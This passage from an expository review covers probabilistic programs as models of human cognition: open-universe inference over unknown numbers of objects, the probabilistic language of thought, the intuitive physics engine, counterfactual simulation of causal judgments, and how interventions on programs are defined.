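The second definition works like the time-sliced networks described earlier, but for any number of aircraft. The third is a number statement that applies separately to each aircraft at each moment. Each blip it creates has a recorded source, the aircraft that produced it. Two blips show the same aircraft if they have the same source. A blip far from any known track could be a false alarm or the first sign of another aircraft, and conditioning gives the probability of each.

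Arora and colleagues use a simpler version without movement. It has an average of four fixed-wing planes, one helicopter and two false blips, and each aircraft produces one blip on average. Some blips contain a "blade flash", a pattern that a helicopter's rotor can produce. The flash appears in 90 percent of blips from helicopters with short rotors, 60 percent from those with long rotors, 10 percent from planes and 1 percent of false blips. Helicopters produce only one blip in seven but about 63 percent of the blips with a flash.

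In this model, a helicopter has a rotor length and a plane does not. Whether the variable exists therefore depends on the type of aircraft, which is itself uncertain. A fixed graph can imitate this by including a rotor length for every possible aircraft and ignoring it for planes. It can also handle an unknown number of objects if somebody sets a maximum. In the urn with an average of six balls, there is less than a two-in-a-million chance of more than 20. A graph with a counter and 20 numbered places would therefore give almost the same answers. But someone must choose the maximum before seeing any data, and a larger urn or a busier sky may need another graph. (A later section considers what it would mean to set the number of aircraft from outside.)

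### Estimating a number one can't see

People also draw conclusions about objects they have never observed. In *Object discovery and identification* (2009), Kemp, Jern and Xu showed 12 adults a computer display of an urn and a robotic arm that drew balls at random and put them back. Each ball had a serial number, such as "QXR182", that was visible only under ultraviolet light and did not indicate how many balls there were. On some draws, the arm held the ball under the light so that people could read its number.

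In one condition, the first four draws were all the same ball, and in another they were four different balls. People then judged how likely the fifth draw was to be the first ball again, and how likely it was to be a ball they had never seen. At the end, they rated how likely the urn was to hold each number of balls from 1 to 12, and how likely it was to hold more than 12.

Kemp and colleagues compared the answers with a model in the style of BLOG. The model initially favours small numbers of balls: the probability of *n* balls is proportional to 1/*n*, up to 1,000. Each draw is equally likely to be any ball. If we ignore the balls' colours, the second draw has a 22 percent chance of being the first ball again. After four draws of the same ball, the chance of drawing it a fifth time is 96 percent. The chance of drawing a new ball rises from 78 percent on the second draw to 89 percent on the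 fifth if the first four balls were all different.

People's judgments changed in the same directions. Those who kept seeing the same ball became more confident that they would see it again and thought the urn held few balls. Those who kept seeing different balls became more confident that the next would be new and thought the urn held many, including some they had not yet seen.

Two rival models do worse. In a Dirichlet process model, which psychologists have used to explain how people form categories, the chance of a new ball depends only on the number of draws so far, so it is the same whether the last four draws were of one ball or four different balls. In the more flexible Pitman-Yor model, the chance can differ between these cases, but no setting of the model predicts that people become more confident of seeing a new ball as new balls keep appearing. Both models also assume an infinite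 supply of balls, so they cannot estimate how many are in the urn.

In another experiment with the same people, the arm drew some grey balls without revealing their serial numbers. All four white draws were of the same ball. With as many grey draws as white ones, a natural guess is that the urn holds one ball of each colour. With three times as many grey draws as white ones, people's estimates of the total number of balls rose as the model predicts, though not to the exact number, so they had learned about the number of balls from draws they could not identify.

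The model failed when there was little evidence. In three conditions that revealed few useful serial numbers, it still favoured small numbers of balls, whereas most people rated all 13 options as equally likely. The experiment also had only 12 participants. It is good evidence that people can treat the number of objects as unknown and learn about it, which the ping-pong experiments did not test, but weaker evidence that they use a program. This is because Kemp and colleagues set a maximum of 1,000 balls and calculated the model's predictions by going through every possible urn.

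### Are concepts functions?

Goodman and colleagues propose that people's concepts in general work like the functions in these programs. Their proposal, called the probabilistic language of thought hypothesis, builds on an older idea, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that thoughts are made of concepts in much the way that sentences are made of words. Combining concepts this way would explain how people with limited experience can think about an unlimited number of situations. Goodman and colleagues add that each combination also specifies how likely various situations are. In its formal version, the hypothesis is that concepts are functions with random choices, written in a universal probabilistic programming language.

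A language is universal in this sense if it can express every computable probability distribution, meaning any distribution whose probabilities an algorithm can calculate to as many digits as we like. The stochastic lambda calculus, the mathematical system behind Church, has only four ingredients: names, a way to define a function, a way to apply one, and a fair coin flip that chooses between two expressions. Goodman and colleagues state a theorem, without proof, that these are enough to make it universal.

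They do prove the simplest case, that a fair coin can imitate any biased one. Suppose we want "yes" with a chance of one third. In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101…, with 0 and 1 alternating forever. We build a random binary number by flipping the fair coin for each digit, and stop at the first digit that differs from the same digit of 1/3. If ours is smaller, the answer is yes, and if it is larger, no. We can get a yes only at even-numbered digits, where 1/3 has a 1. The chances of this are 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, which add up to 1/3.

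Because conditioning is an ordinary function in Church, a program about something else can include a model of a person's reasoning. To address the coach's objection that players go easy on weak opponents, Goodman and colleagues offer a version of the tug-of-war program in which a player effectively asks, "How should I act, such that my team will win?" The program samples an action conditional on the team winning.

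Suppose a player is initially as likely to slack as to try. In an even match, the team wins half the time if the player tries and a quarter of the time if the player slacks. If the team wins, the chance that the player slacked is one third. Against weak opponents, the team might win 99 percent of the time with effort and 96 percent without, so the chance that the player slacked, given a win, is 49 percent. In a hopeless match, where effort raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 2 percent, that chance is 20 percent. The program therefore implies that winning players are most likely to have tried when they had almost no chance, which many sports fans would dispute.

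One objection is that if programs can express every computable model, some program would have fitted any answers people gave about ping-pong. Calling people's concepts programs therefore seems to rule out hardly anything. For example, Gerstenberg and Goodman point out that assuming a higher rate of laziness would fix the one failed prediction in the ping-pong experiment, even though participants had been told that the rate was 10 percent.

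The best reply is that an experiment can refute a particular program even if it can't refute the language the program is written in. Similarly, physicists can write a great many possible laws as differential equations, and they test the laws rather than the mathematics. The program for deliberate laziness makes a prediction about hopeless matches that an experiment could refute. Anyone who raises the rate of laziness to fix one ping-pong prediction must also use the new rate for all the other tournaments, including those with the commentator. Causal graphs are similarly flexible. With enough arrows, a causal Bayes net can represent any set of probabilities for a finite list of yes-or-no variables, and a net makes testable predictions only because some arrows are missing.

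Under this hypothesis, people can use the concepts they have learned to build others, so an idea that once took a long program may later take a short one. Goodman and colleagues expect short programs to be easier to learn, and they cite successful models of how people learn number concepts and handwritten characters. But which programs are short depends on the concepts a person starts with. Universality doesn't help identify these, because every universal language can express the same models. The theorem means that modellers will not run out of ways to describe what people know, but evidence that people think in programs has to come from specific programs that predict what people do.

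### What an open list costs

Gerstenberg and Goodman's participants spent about 22 seconds on each tournament, including the time they spent looking at it. Computers can take much longer to answer questions about an unknown number of objects.

The graph behind such a model can be infinite. In the urn example, the colour we see on one draw has infinitely many possible causes, because we might have drawn any of an unlimited number of balls. But a single run needs only the number of balls, which ball was drawn and that ball's colour, so the computer can fill in these values in order and leave the rest blank. Milch and colleagues showed that this kind of method can answer any question in a large part of their language, given enough time. Ferris calls its simplest form, rejection sampling, "very slow, but decidable".

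Faster methods usually start with one possible situation and change it a little at a time, visiting each situation about as often as its probability warrants over many steps. In an open universe, even a small change can produce an impossible situation. Suppose the current situation includes a plane, and the computer tries changing it to a helicopter. A helicopter must have a rotor length, but the plane has none, so the computer rejects the change. It must instead add a new helicopter and later reassign the blip to it.

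Arora and colleagues solved this by removing everything that depends on the type of aircraft before changing the type, then drawing whatever the new type requires. In the radar model, their method found the right probability in under a second, while BLOG's older general-purpose method was still far off after 30 seconds, even with only six blips on the screen. In the example with weighed balls, the new method was no better than the old one once both ran on the same improved software, because it did not yet work for continuous quantities such as weight.

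People can also write an algorithm for one particular model. Arora and Russell, who both worked on the BLOG research, did this with colleagues for NET-VISA, a system that detects earthquakes and explosions to help monitor compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its model resembles the radar example. An unknown number of seismic events send out waves, each monitoring station may or may not detect them, and stations also pick up noise. The system looks for the set of events that best explains the detections around the world. NET-VISA shows that open-universe models can work outside the laboratory, but that a serious application may need its own algorithm.

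Inference can be slow in ordinary Bayes nets as well as in open universes. Even approximate answers in Bayes nets are NP-hard to calculate, so no known method is fast in every case. In *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*, Ge, Juba and Nilsson (2025) therefore look for a class of questions that a computer can always answer quickly. They prove that a probability must lie above or below a certain value instead of estimating it by sampling.

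One example asks for the probability that Mark Antony is at war with Octavian. One rule is that if two people are in a love triangle over a third, the chance of war between them is at least 75 percent. Another is that everybody else in the universe is in a love triangle with Antony over Cleopatra. There may be infinitely many people, but the rules name only Antony and Cleopatra and apply to everyone else in the same way. The computer can therefore replace everyone else with a few stand-ins. It needs only as many as the largest number of unnamed people that any one rule refers to, which is three here. It then searches for an algebraic proof and finds one showing that the chance of war between Antony and Octavian is at least 75 percent.

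Ge and colleagues show that if we limit both the number of stand-ins and the complexity of the proofs, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of rules and named individuals. This holds even when the number of objects is unknown or infinite. But nobody knows in advance how complex a proof a given question will need. The method also cannot express the assumption that two quantities are independent. The tug-of-war program assumes this about the strengths of every pair of players, so before any match, knowing Bob's strength doesn't help predict Mary's.

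## Do people predict physical events by running a simulation?

The urn and radar models infer which objects exist. In most everyday scenes, we can see the objects and want to know what they will do, such as whether a stack of dishes will topple. The tug-of-war program determines the winner by comparing two sums, but no short sum predicts whether the dishes will fall. Engineers handle such problems by building a model of the structure and running it. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the brain does much the same.

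In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum turned this suggestion into a program and tested it. They proposed that people predict events using an intuitive physics engine, a mental simulator that runs approximate, noisy physics forward. The name comes from the physics engines that move objects in video games.

People could know everything such a program encodes without running it in their heads. So if the program's answers match theirs, that is evidence about what they know, but showing that they simulate requires other evidence, such as where they look and how many moving objects they can imagine at once.

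### How the engine works

The engine starts from a list of objects with shapes, positions and weights. Battaglia and colleagues took the rules of motion from an existing software package, the Open Dynamics Engine. In outline, their model answers a question about a tower of blocks like this:

```
answer(question, tower):
    repeat several times:
        shift each block at random from where it appears to be
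        choose a small random push
        repeat for each short time step:
            work out the forces on each block
            change its speed, then move it
        record what the question asks about
    report the average
```

Each pass through the outer loop is one run of a probabilistic program. The shifts and the push are the program's random choices, and its trace includes those choices and every block's position at every step.

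The inner loop replaces the equations that a physicist would solve. Suppose a ball drops from rest and the engine updates it 30 times a second. At each step, the engine adds a thirtieth of 9.8 metres per second to the ball's speed, then moves the ball at the new speed for a thirtieth of a second. After one second the ball has fallen 5.06 metres, close to the exact answer of 4.9. The same loop works if the ball hits a shelf on the way down.

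The random shifts account for a viewer's inability to see exactly where each block is. The model matched people best when the shifts were typically 20 percent of a block's shorter side. The push accounts for a possible breeze or knock, and the best match came with a push about as strong as a light tap. For scenes with heavy and light blocks, another setting gives the ratio of their weights.

A block that sticks out over the edge of a table by 45 percent of its width stays put, because its centre is still above the table. But a shift of just 5 percent would tip it, and with typical shifts of 20 percent this happens in about 40 percent of runs. If the block stuck out by only 10 percent, it would fall in about 2 percent of runs. A tower with nine joints as precarious as the first block, each slipping independently, would survive only about one run in a hundred. The engine would therefore predict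 a fall with near certainty, even though the real tower would stand.

### Will the tower fall?

Thirteen people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks, six times each, and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether each tower would fall. After every answer, they saw what gravity would do to the tower. They found the task hard, and their ratings, converted to yes or no, were right 66 percent of the time. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the engine's predictions, but only 0.64 with those of an exact simulation that had no random shifts or pushes. One delicately balanced tower would have stood, but people rated it among the least stable, as the noisy engine predicts.

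Neither practice nor feedback made people's answers more accurate. Ten other people, who never saw what happened to the towers, gave nearly the same ratings. People seem to have had this knowledge before the experiment.

Anyone can tune a model to fit one set of answers, so the later tasks are a better test. For these, Battaglia and colleagues kept the same engine and changed only what the task required. In one, people judged which way a tower would fall. In others, blocks of one colour were ten times as heavy as the rest. In the hardest task, people saw red and yellow blocks on a table, in stacks of various shapes, sometimes with obstacles along the table's edges. They imagined a bump strong enough to knock something off the table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off. Sometimes an arrow showed the direction of the bump.

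| Task | Correlation with engine | Correlation with a simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Will it fall? | 0.92 | 0.64, without noise |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61, without noise |
| Will it fall, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.80 | 0.63, ignoring weight |
| Which way, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41, ignoring weight |
| Which colour falls, bump from any side? | 0.89 | 0.68, ignoring obstacles |
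| Which colour falls, bump from a known side? | 0.86 | 0.64, ignoring obstacles |

The engine fit people's answers best with a weight ratio of 8 to 1, and the true ratio of 10 to 1 fit almost as well. Some pairs of towers had the same shape but differed in which blocks were heavy, and people's answers changed between the two much as the engine's did.

Battaglia and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings without any physics, from features such as the number, position and height of the blocks. This did worse than the simulation in every task, even though they had to choose new features for each experiment. But the result depends on which features one tries. *Human Stability Judgments are Mimicked by Deep Nets* (Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez, 2019) reports that neural networks never trained to judge stability can reproduce people's judgments of towers, so it is risky to infer from towers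 alone that people run a simulation. A later section discusses whether such networks contain anything like physical objects.

The features offer no way to move from one question to the next. Someone who can tell whether a tower will fall can also say which way it will fall, and can adjust the prediction as soon as they hear that the dark blocks are heavy. In the engine, a different question changes only what the program records at the end of each run. In *Probabilistic simulation supports generalizable intuitive physics*, Wang, Jedoui and colleagues looked for the same flexibility across seven kinds of scene by asking people whether or where two objects would touch. People were accurate and agreed closely with one another, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noisy simulation.

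People probably run the program only a few times per judgment. A viewer who ran it 100 times for the overhanging block would almost always put the chance of falling between 30 and 50 percent, whereas one who ran it five times would often say 20 percent on one occasion and 60 on another. Battaglia and colleagues compared the variation in people's answers about the same tower with the variation in the engine's, and estimated that people use three to seven runs. The estimate assumes that the variation in people's answers comes from sampling rather than, say, inattention. Samples this small were enough to predict people's average answers well.

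The engine's random shifts may not match how people represent a tower. In *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, people rebuilding towers from memory tended to make them more stable, whereas random shifts usually make a precarious tower less stable. Viewers in the original experiments could see the tower, however, so a fuller model may need to treat seeing and remembering differently.

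### Did one ball cause the other to go in?

Physical knowledge also lets us judge causes after the event. Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. To decide whether A caused this, we could imagine the scene without A and see where B ends up. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) tests a model based on this idea, using clips of colliding billiard balls. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) identifies what such judgments require: a model of how the world produces events, a way to change something in it, and the ability to simulate what follows.

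For a clip with two balls, the model works as follows:

1. Keep everything that happened up to the collision.
2. Remove A, so that B carries on along its old path.
3. Turn B slightly in a random direction at every step, to allow for the viewer's uncertainty.
4. Repeat many times and count how often B's fate differs from what really happened.

A gets a high rating as the cause if B went through the gate in the clip but misses it in nearly every run, and a middle rating if B misses in half of the runs. The random turns that fit people's judgments best had a standard deviation of 0.9 degrees. After 60 steps, they typically leave B off course by about 7 percent of the distance it has travelled, so the viewer is less certain whether B will go through a gate that is far away. In one close case, B went through in 572 of 1,000 runs.

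In a preliminary study, 41 people watched 18 clips and judged whether ball A had caused ball B to go in or prevented it from doing so. Another 41 judged whether B would have gone in without A. The two groups' average answers correlated at 0.96. But the clips also differed in how the balls actually moved, so the first group might have judged A's role from the angle or speed of the collision, without considering what B would have done in A's absence.

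Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore made pairs of clips in which the balls move identically. In one pair, a brick lies where it would have blocked B if A had not been there, but only in one of the clips; in the other, it is out of the way. Another pair includes a "teleport" that, when on, would have moved B to a different place, heading for the gate, if A had not been there. The teleport is on in one clip and off in the other, and B never reaches it in either.

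People judged the two clips in each pair very differently. Gerstenberg's *Understanding "why"* gives average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two matched pairs. In one pair, the clips were rated 90 and 9 for whether A prevented B from going in. In the other, they were rated 87 and 19 for whether A caused B to go in. No theory that considers only what actually happened to the balls can explain these differences. People are also unlikely to be relying on memories of similar scenes, since nobody has everyday experience of teleports.

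Across all 18 clips, which 82 people watched, the noisy simulation correlated at 0.96 with people's beliefs about what would have happened without A, compared with 0.86 for the simulation without noise. Those beliefs correlated at 0.95 with the causal ratings. This second correlation was higher for people who answered the counterfactual questions before rating causes (0.99) than for those who answered them after (0.92). After each counterfactual answer, the experimenters showed people what B would have done, so the first group already knew this when they rated causes. The questions may also have prompted them to think about causes counterfactually.

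Eye movements suggest that people imagine where B would have gone without A, even when they aren't asked to. While viewers decided whether A had prevented B from going through the gate, 33 percent of the looks that Gerstenberg reports followed the path B would have taken alone. When other viewers watched the same kind of clip to decide whether B completely missed the gate, 1 percent did. This is some of the best evidence that people simulate, since someone who applied a rule to the collision would have no need to look at that empty part of the table.

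### Two balls that both seem responsible

Removing a ball isn't always enough. Imagine a row of three balls in front of a gate, in which the first hits the second and the second knocks the third in. Without the second ball, the first would have knocked the third in anyway. Yet most people think the second ball had something to do with it. Gerstenberg and colleagues add further tests for such cases, each of which is another change to the scene:

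- **Whether.** Remove the ball. Would the target's fate have been different?
- **How.** Nudge the ball's starting position slightly. Would the target have arrived at a slightly different place or time?
- **Sufficient.** Take away the other candidate, then ask whether this ball makes the difference between success and failure.

The second ball in the row fails the "whether" test but passes the "how" test. In an experiment on how much each test matters, 41 people rated the responsibility of two balls in each of 32 clips. The model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.61 when it used only the "whether" test, 0.82 when it also used the "how" test, and 0.87 when it used all three tests. A rival model that used ten cues from what actually happened, such as the balls' speed and contact, reached 0.77.

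The full model still fails in a simple case, where one ball knocks the target in just before another would have. Almost everyone gave the first ball nearly full responsibility and the second none, but the fitted model gives the first about 75 out of 100, because the target would have gone in without it. In other clips, where a ball knocked away an obstacle that would have stopped the target, some people gave the ball a high rating and others almost zero. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people weigh the tests differently, which is plausible but gives the model more freedom to fit the data.

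### Why a graph of events misses the difference

If we describe the brick clips with one node for each event, "A hits B" and "B goes through the gate", the two graphs look the same, because both events happen in both clips. To get the right causal judgments, a modeller must give the graphs different equations, one in which B goes through the gate only if A hits it and one in which B goes through either way.

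The graph doesn't show which equation belongs to which clip. The modeller works that out by looking at the brick and where B was heading. Adding a node for "the brick blocks B's path" doesn't help much, since someone must still decide whether the brick is in the way. In the close case, the graph needs a probability of about 57 percent, which also has to come from outside the graph. The graph also represents a grazing collision and a head-on one the same way, as "A hits B", though they send B in different directions.

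A finer graph can avoid this. The time-sliced networks described earlier could have variables for each ball's position and velocity in every frame. Position and velocity take two numbers each on a flat table, so three balls over ten seconds, at 30 frames a second, need 3,600 variables. The equations would be the engine's own rules of motion, repeated for every frame, and the graph would give the same predictions as the simulator. The collision experiments are therefore evidence against graphs whose variables are whole events. They do not rule out every graph with a fixed list of variables. (The next section explains what removing a ball amounts to formally.)

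Another of Gerstenberg's experiments shows how awkward it can be to list events in advance. A ball drops through one of three holes into a box of obstacles and lands on the floor. People's average predictions of where it will land have a correlation of 0.99 with those of a noisy simulation. People can also be asked to infer which hole the ball came from, given where it landed and the sounds it made.

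In one example, the listener hears bumps at times 37 and 77. The model simulates several drops from each of three holes. Drops from the first hole produce three bumps, at times such as 16, 60 and 99. Drops from the second produce two, at about 37 and 78, and drops from the third produce one, at 45. The model compares the times, penalizes runs with the wrong number of bumps, and combines the result with how close each simulated ball lands to the real one. A graph with a node for each bump would need enough nodes for the largest possible number of bumps. A simulator records bumps as they happen, and so could a graph with a variable for each frame.

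### What simulation explains badly

A jar of marbles with its lid screwed on rolls around in the back of a van. We can be certain that the marbles will still be in the jar when the van stops, without knowing how many there are or how rough the road is. A simulation would need a specific road and number of marbles, and would have to compute every collision. Even then, five runs could not justify certainty. We can reach the conclusion directly from the rule that solid objects don't leave closed containers.

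Davis and Marcus use cases like this in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning* to criticize simulation as a general method. They argue that it works best for making predictions from complete information and can play "at most a limited role" in many other problems. Their paper is about computers, but people face the same problems and often solve them easily. The jar is a strong objection to the idea that all physical reasoning is simulation, but people could still simulate towers, where they can see the blocks and no simple rule gives the answer.

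Some of people's mistakes are harder to reconcile with the engine. Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely an event was, or how likely two events were to happen together. People consistently rated both events happening as more likely than one of them happening. For example, if a blue ball were rolling towards a red one near a hole, the mistake would be to rate "the blue ball hits the red one and the red one falls in" as more likely than "the red one falls in".

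A viewer who simulated the whole scene and counted runs should not do this, because every run in which both things happen is also a run in which the red ball falls in. With only five runs for each question, random error would sometimes reverse the order of the two estimates, but the errors would go in both directions and cancel out over many people.

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, reply that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. A viewer asked only about the red ball may leave out the blue one, so nothing in the simulation pushes the red ball towards the hole. The longer question mentions the blue ball, so the viewer includes it and simulates the collision. Bass and colleagues report that a model of this kind fits people's errors closely.

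This reply keeps simulation but gives up the guarantee that answers are consistent with each other. The programs in the earlier sections had that guarantee because every answer came from one set of possible situations. If people leave out different objects for different questions, they are in effect running different programs, and this reply still needs an explanation of how they choose what to leave out. Mentioning an object in the question seems to affect the choice, but that cannot explain everyday predictions, where nobody supplies the question.

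Other errors may arise because people use shortcuts like those that make video games fast. Game engines often stop updating an object at rest until something touches it, and they replace complicated shapes with simple ones when checking for collisions. Battaglia and colleagues found that an engine that only roughly estimates where an object's weight lies can explain mistakes people make about objects with hollows or notches. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* cites further cases in which a simplified simulation makes the same errors as people.

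Shortcuts are a good explanation when they predict mistakes that nobody has looked for yet. If researchers add shortcuts only after finding a mistake, they could defend almost any engine. The same paper points out that people could reason from general rules about how objects behave, which might be as flexible as simulation. Such rules would be a much stronger rival than the features Battaglia and colleagues tested, because they would not need changing for every task.

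### How many moving objects can people imagine?

According to *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), people can probably imagine only one moving object at a time, so a simulation that updates ten blocks at every step would probably be hard to run in the imagination. In a series of experiments, people seemed to move imagined objects one after another instead of together. The limit remained when objects passed out of sight in realistic scenes and when the physics was extremely simple, and neither noise nor a lack of motivation explained it.

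This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simulate every block, as the engine does. Perhaps they don't need to follow ten falling blocks. Imagining the first block slipping may be enough to predict that a tower will fall. Judging which colour will lose more blocks after a bump seems to require more, yet the engine predicted people's answers to that question well. People might imagine one block in each stack, or treat a whole stack as a single object. The engine's good predictions would then show that people's shortcuts usually lead to the right answer, not that they simulate every block.

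The billiard experiments may reflect the same limit. The best-fitting noise was 0.9 degrees with two balls, where removing one left a single ball to follow, and 2 degrees with three balls, where the two that remained might collide. The simulation's correlation with people's beliefs about what would have happened also fell, from 0.96 to 0.86. Gerstenberg and colleagues attribute the extra noise to the difficulty of working out collisions, but someone who had to imagine the two balls one at a time would also find it hard to tell when they would meet.

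### When people stop simulating

If simulation is so demanding, people have reason to avoid it when a simpler method will do. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) proposes that people simulate over short times and switch to a linear formula beyond that. People in the study predicted how far a container must tilt before marbles pour out. Simulation explained their answers when the marbles would pour out soon. When the simulated pour took longer than a certain time, the linear formula fitted better, and the errors people made also changed.

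Felix Sosa, Samuel Gershman and Tomer Ullman reached a similar view in 2025 after asking people whether a falling ball would touch a target. They found two results that pure simulation does not predict. People took longer to answer when no straight path led from the ball to the target, even if the simulated fall lasted equally long. People also made mistakes that would be expected from someone who had drawn a straight line instead of following the ball.

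Earlier studies may have reached such different conclusions because they used different scenes. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023) note that experiments in favour of simulation tend to use complicated towers, where simple rules are hard to apply. Balance beams, with weights at various distances from the middle, have long been the standard way to study rules. When the distances are equal, for example, the heavier side goes down, and no simulation is necessary. *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics* tested people on more realistic beams and argues that physical reasoning needs both simulation and rules. Smith and colleagues propose that the mind picks whichever gives a good enough answer for the least effort.

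The view that people switch between two methods is more believable than either extreme, and Battaglia and Tenenbaum were among the original proponents of the engine. But a theory with two methods can explain more results than a theory with one, even if it is wrong, so it needs to predict in advance when people will switch. The marble study predicts the switch from simulated time, and Sosa and colleagues predict it from whether a straight path is available. Nobody has shown that the same principle covers both.

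Brain recordings can help test whether the brain simulates events step by step. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* studied monkeys that had to intercept a moving ball. Activity in part of the frontal cortex tracked the ball's position even while the ball was hidden, as expected if the monkeys were simulating its path. The task used only one ball, so it doesn't test whether a brain can do the same for a tower. In people, a network of brain regions responds to physical scenes. A 2026 Vision Sciences Society symposium, *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines*, still listed as open questions what these regions compute and whether physical reasoning depends on them.

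### What a few summary variables could explain

A small graph would explain some of these findings just as well. For the jar, it needs only two variables, whether the lid is on and whether the marbles are inside. For a balance beam, it needs the weights and their distances. For long pours, a straight-line formula fits better than the simulator. Even in the clips with three balls, the cue that contributed most to the rival model's fit was whether a ball passed on force to the target, which is the same as the "how" test. A single yes-or-no variable therefore accounts for a good part of the counterfactual model's success.

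A small graph can predict the ratings for the matched clips once it has a variable for "B would have gone in without A", but the value of that variable depends on the brick, the teleport, the walls and B's path. People judge roughly correctly whether B would have gone in, even for arrangements they have never seen. Unless the model can work out B's path from the layout of the scene, a modeller would have to supply the value for every new clip. A small graph would have the same problem with the towers if it had to cover falling, direction, weight and bumps. A few well-chosen variables might be enough for each task alone, but people went from one task to another without having to learn new variables.

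Even if people need a simulator to make these predictions, they may not need an open list of variables. Every tower had ten blocks, the billiard clips had two or three balls, and nothing split or appeared partway through, so a large enough time-sliced graph could reproduce every run of the engine. A dropped plate would be a better test, because the number of pieces depends on how it lands, and people have to predict where the pieces will go before any of them exists.

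## What does it mean to intervene on a program, and when does a program equal a causal graph?

To decide whether one billiard ball caused another to go in, people seem to imagine the scene without the first ball. In a structural causal model (SCM), each variable has exactly one equation, so we can make a change like this by replacing that equation. In a program, however, several lines may set the same variable at different times, and some variables may not exist until the program runs. We therefore need a definition of intervention for programs before we can ask when a program and a graph are the same causal model.

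### Holding a value fixed while the code runs

Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017), defines an intervention as a change to a program's code. The edited program first sets the chosen variables to their new values. It then runs the original instructions without letting them change those variables. Any instruction that reads one of the variables uses its fixed value.

One of Icard's examples is a race between a tortoise and a hare. The tortoise starts one place ahead and moves one place at every step. The hare mostly rests, but at each step it has a one-in-four chance of jumping between one and seven places. The race ends when the hare catches up:

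```
tortoise(0) = 1;  hare(0) = 0;  t = 0
while hare(t) < tortoise(t):
    tortoise(t+1) = tortoise(t) + 1
    hare(t+1)     = hare(t)
    with chance 1/4:
        hare(t+1) = hare(t) + a whole number from 1 to 7
    t = t + 1
```

The probability that the hare has caught up by step 2 is about 0.36. It can catch up at step 1, when the tortoise is at 2, by jumping at least two places, which has a probability of 1/4 × 6/7, or about 0.21. It can also rest at step 1 and jump at least three places at step 2, which adds 0.13, or jump one place and then at least two more, which adds a little under 0.01.

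Now suppose we put the hare at position 1 after the first step, wherever it would otherwise have been. The computer still draws a random jump for that step, but the result no longer moves the hare. To catch up by step 2, the hare must now jump at least two places on that step, which has a chance of about 0.21. The intervention lowers the chance of catching up because it rules out a long first jump.

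Seeing the hare at a position and putting it there also lead to different conclusions about where it was earlier, as they should. If we see the hare at position 1 after two steps, it is equally likely to have jumped at either step, so there is a 50 percent chance that it was already there after the first. If we put it there at step 2, the chance that it was already there after the first step is only 1 in 28, the ordinary chance of a one-place jump.

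Icard uses Pearl's three steps to evaluate counterfactuals. Suppose the hare jumped one place, rested, and then jumped three places, which brought it level with the tortoise at position 4. To find out whether it would have caught up by then without its first jump, we first recover the random draws behind these moves from the positions. We then hold the hare at 0 after the first step, and finally run the program again with the same draws. The hare reaches only 3 while the tortoise is at 4, so it would not have caught up.

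The imagined race then continues to a fourth step, which the real race never had, so the computer has to make a new draw. The hare must jump at least two places to reach the tortoise at 5, so its chance of catching up by step 4 is 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14, or about 21 percent. If we held the hare at 0 after the first step of a new race, with no past results to account for, the chance would be about 38 percent. The counterfactual chance is lower because we know the hare rested at step 2 and jumped only three places at step 3.

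Removing a billiard ball is the same kind of intervention, applied to many variables at once. We fix the ball's position at a point off the table in every frame from the collision onwards.

Many real interventions do not set a variable to an exact value, so Witty, Jensen and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis*, also allow other edits to a program's code. They ask whether a student's belief in her ability helps her succeed at a research project, given that skill affects both belief and success. Each of the following interventions changes one or two lines of the program. An imaginary pill would set her belief to a fixed value. Encouragement from an advisor would raise her belief by some amount but leave it dependent on her skill. Taking a test might improve her skill a little and make her belief match it much more closely.

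Witty and colleagues simulated ten students in each condition, using a program in which belief mattered. Their system assigned a low probability to belief mattering when it had only the observations, and a higher one as they added the experiments. A modeller could make the same changes to the equations of an SCM, so flexible interventions alone are not a reason to prefer code.

### Five more students

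In Icard's next example, students who forgot their pencils can borrow one for an exam, but only if there are enough spares for everybody who needs one. Otherwise nobody gets one, out of fairness. Suppose everyone turns out to be prepared. If five more students had come, would they all have been prepared too?

That depends on why there were enough pencils. Somebody may make sure that the supply always matches the number of students, or there may just have been plenty that day. Icard leaves the probabilities open, so let us assume that ten students come, none ever brings a pencil, and the two explanations start out equally likely:

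```
guaranteed = yes or no, equally likely
students   = 10
pencils    = students                  if guaranteed
             0 to 19, equally likely   otherwise
for each student:
    prepared = yes if pencils ≥ students, else no
```

Everyone is certain to be prepared with the guarantee, but without it they are prepared only if there are between 10 and 19 pencils, which happens half the time. Learning that everyone was prepared therefore raises the probability of the guarantee from 1/2 to 2/3.

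Next, we set the number of students to 15. If there is a guarantee, the program now supplies 15 pencils. If there isn't, the number of pencils doesn't change. It is still from 10 to 19, and is at least 15 in half of these cases. The probability that all 15 students would have been prepared is therefore 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. If we had not known that the first ten were prepared, the probability would have been 5/8.

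Like Alice in the tug-of-war game, the five extra students require no new code. Icard claims only that programs handle such cases naturally, not that other formalisms can't handle them.

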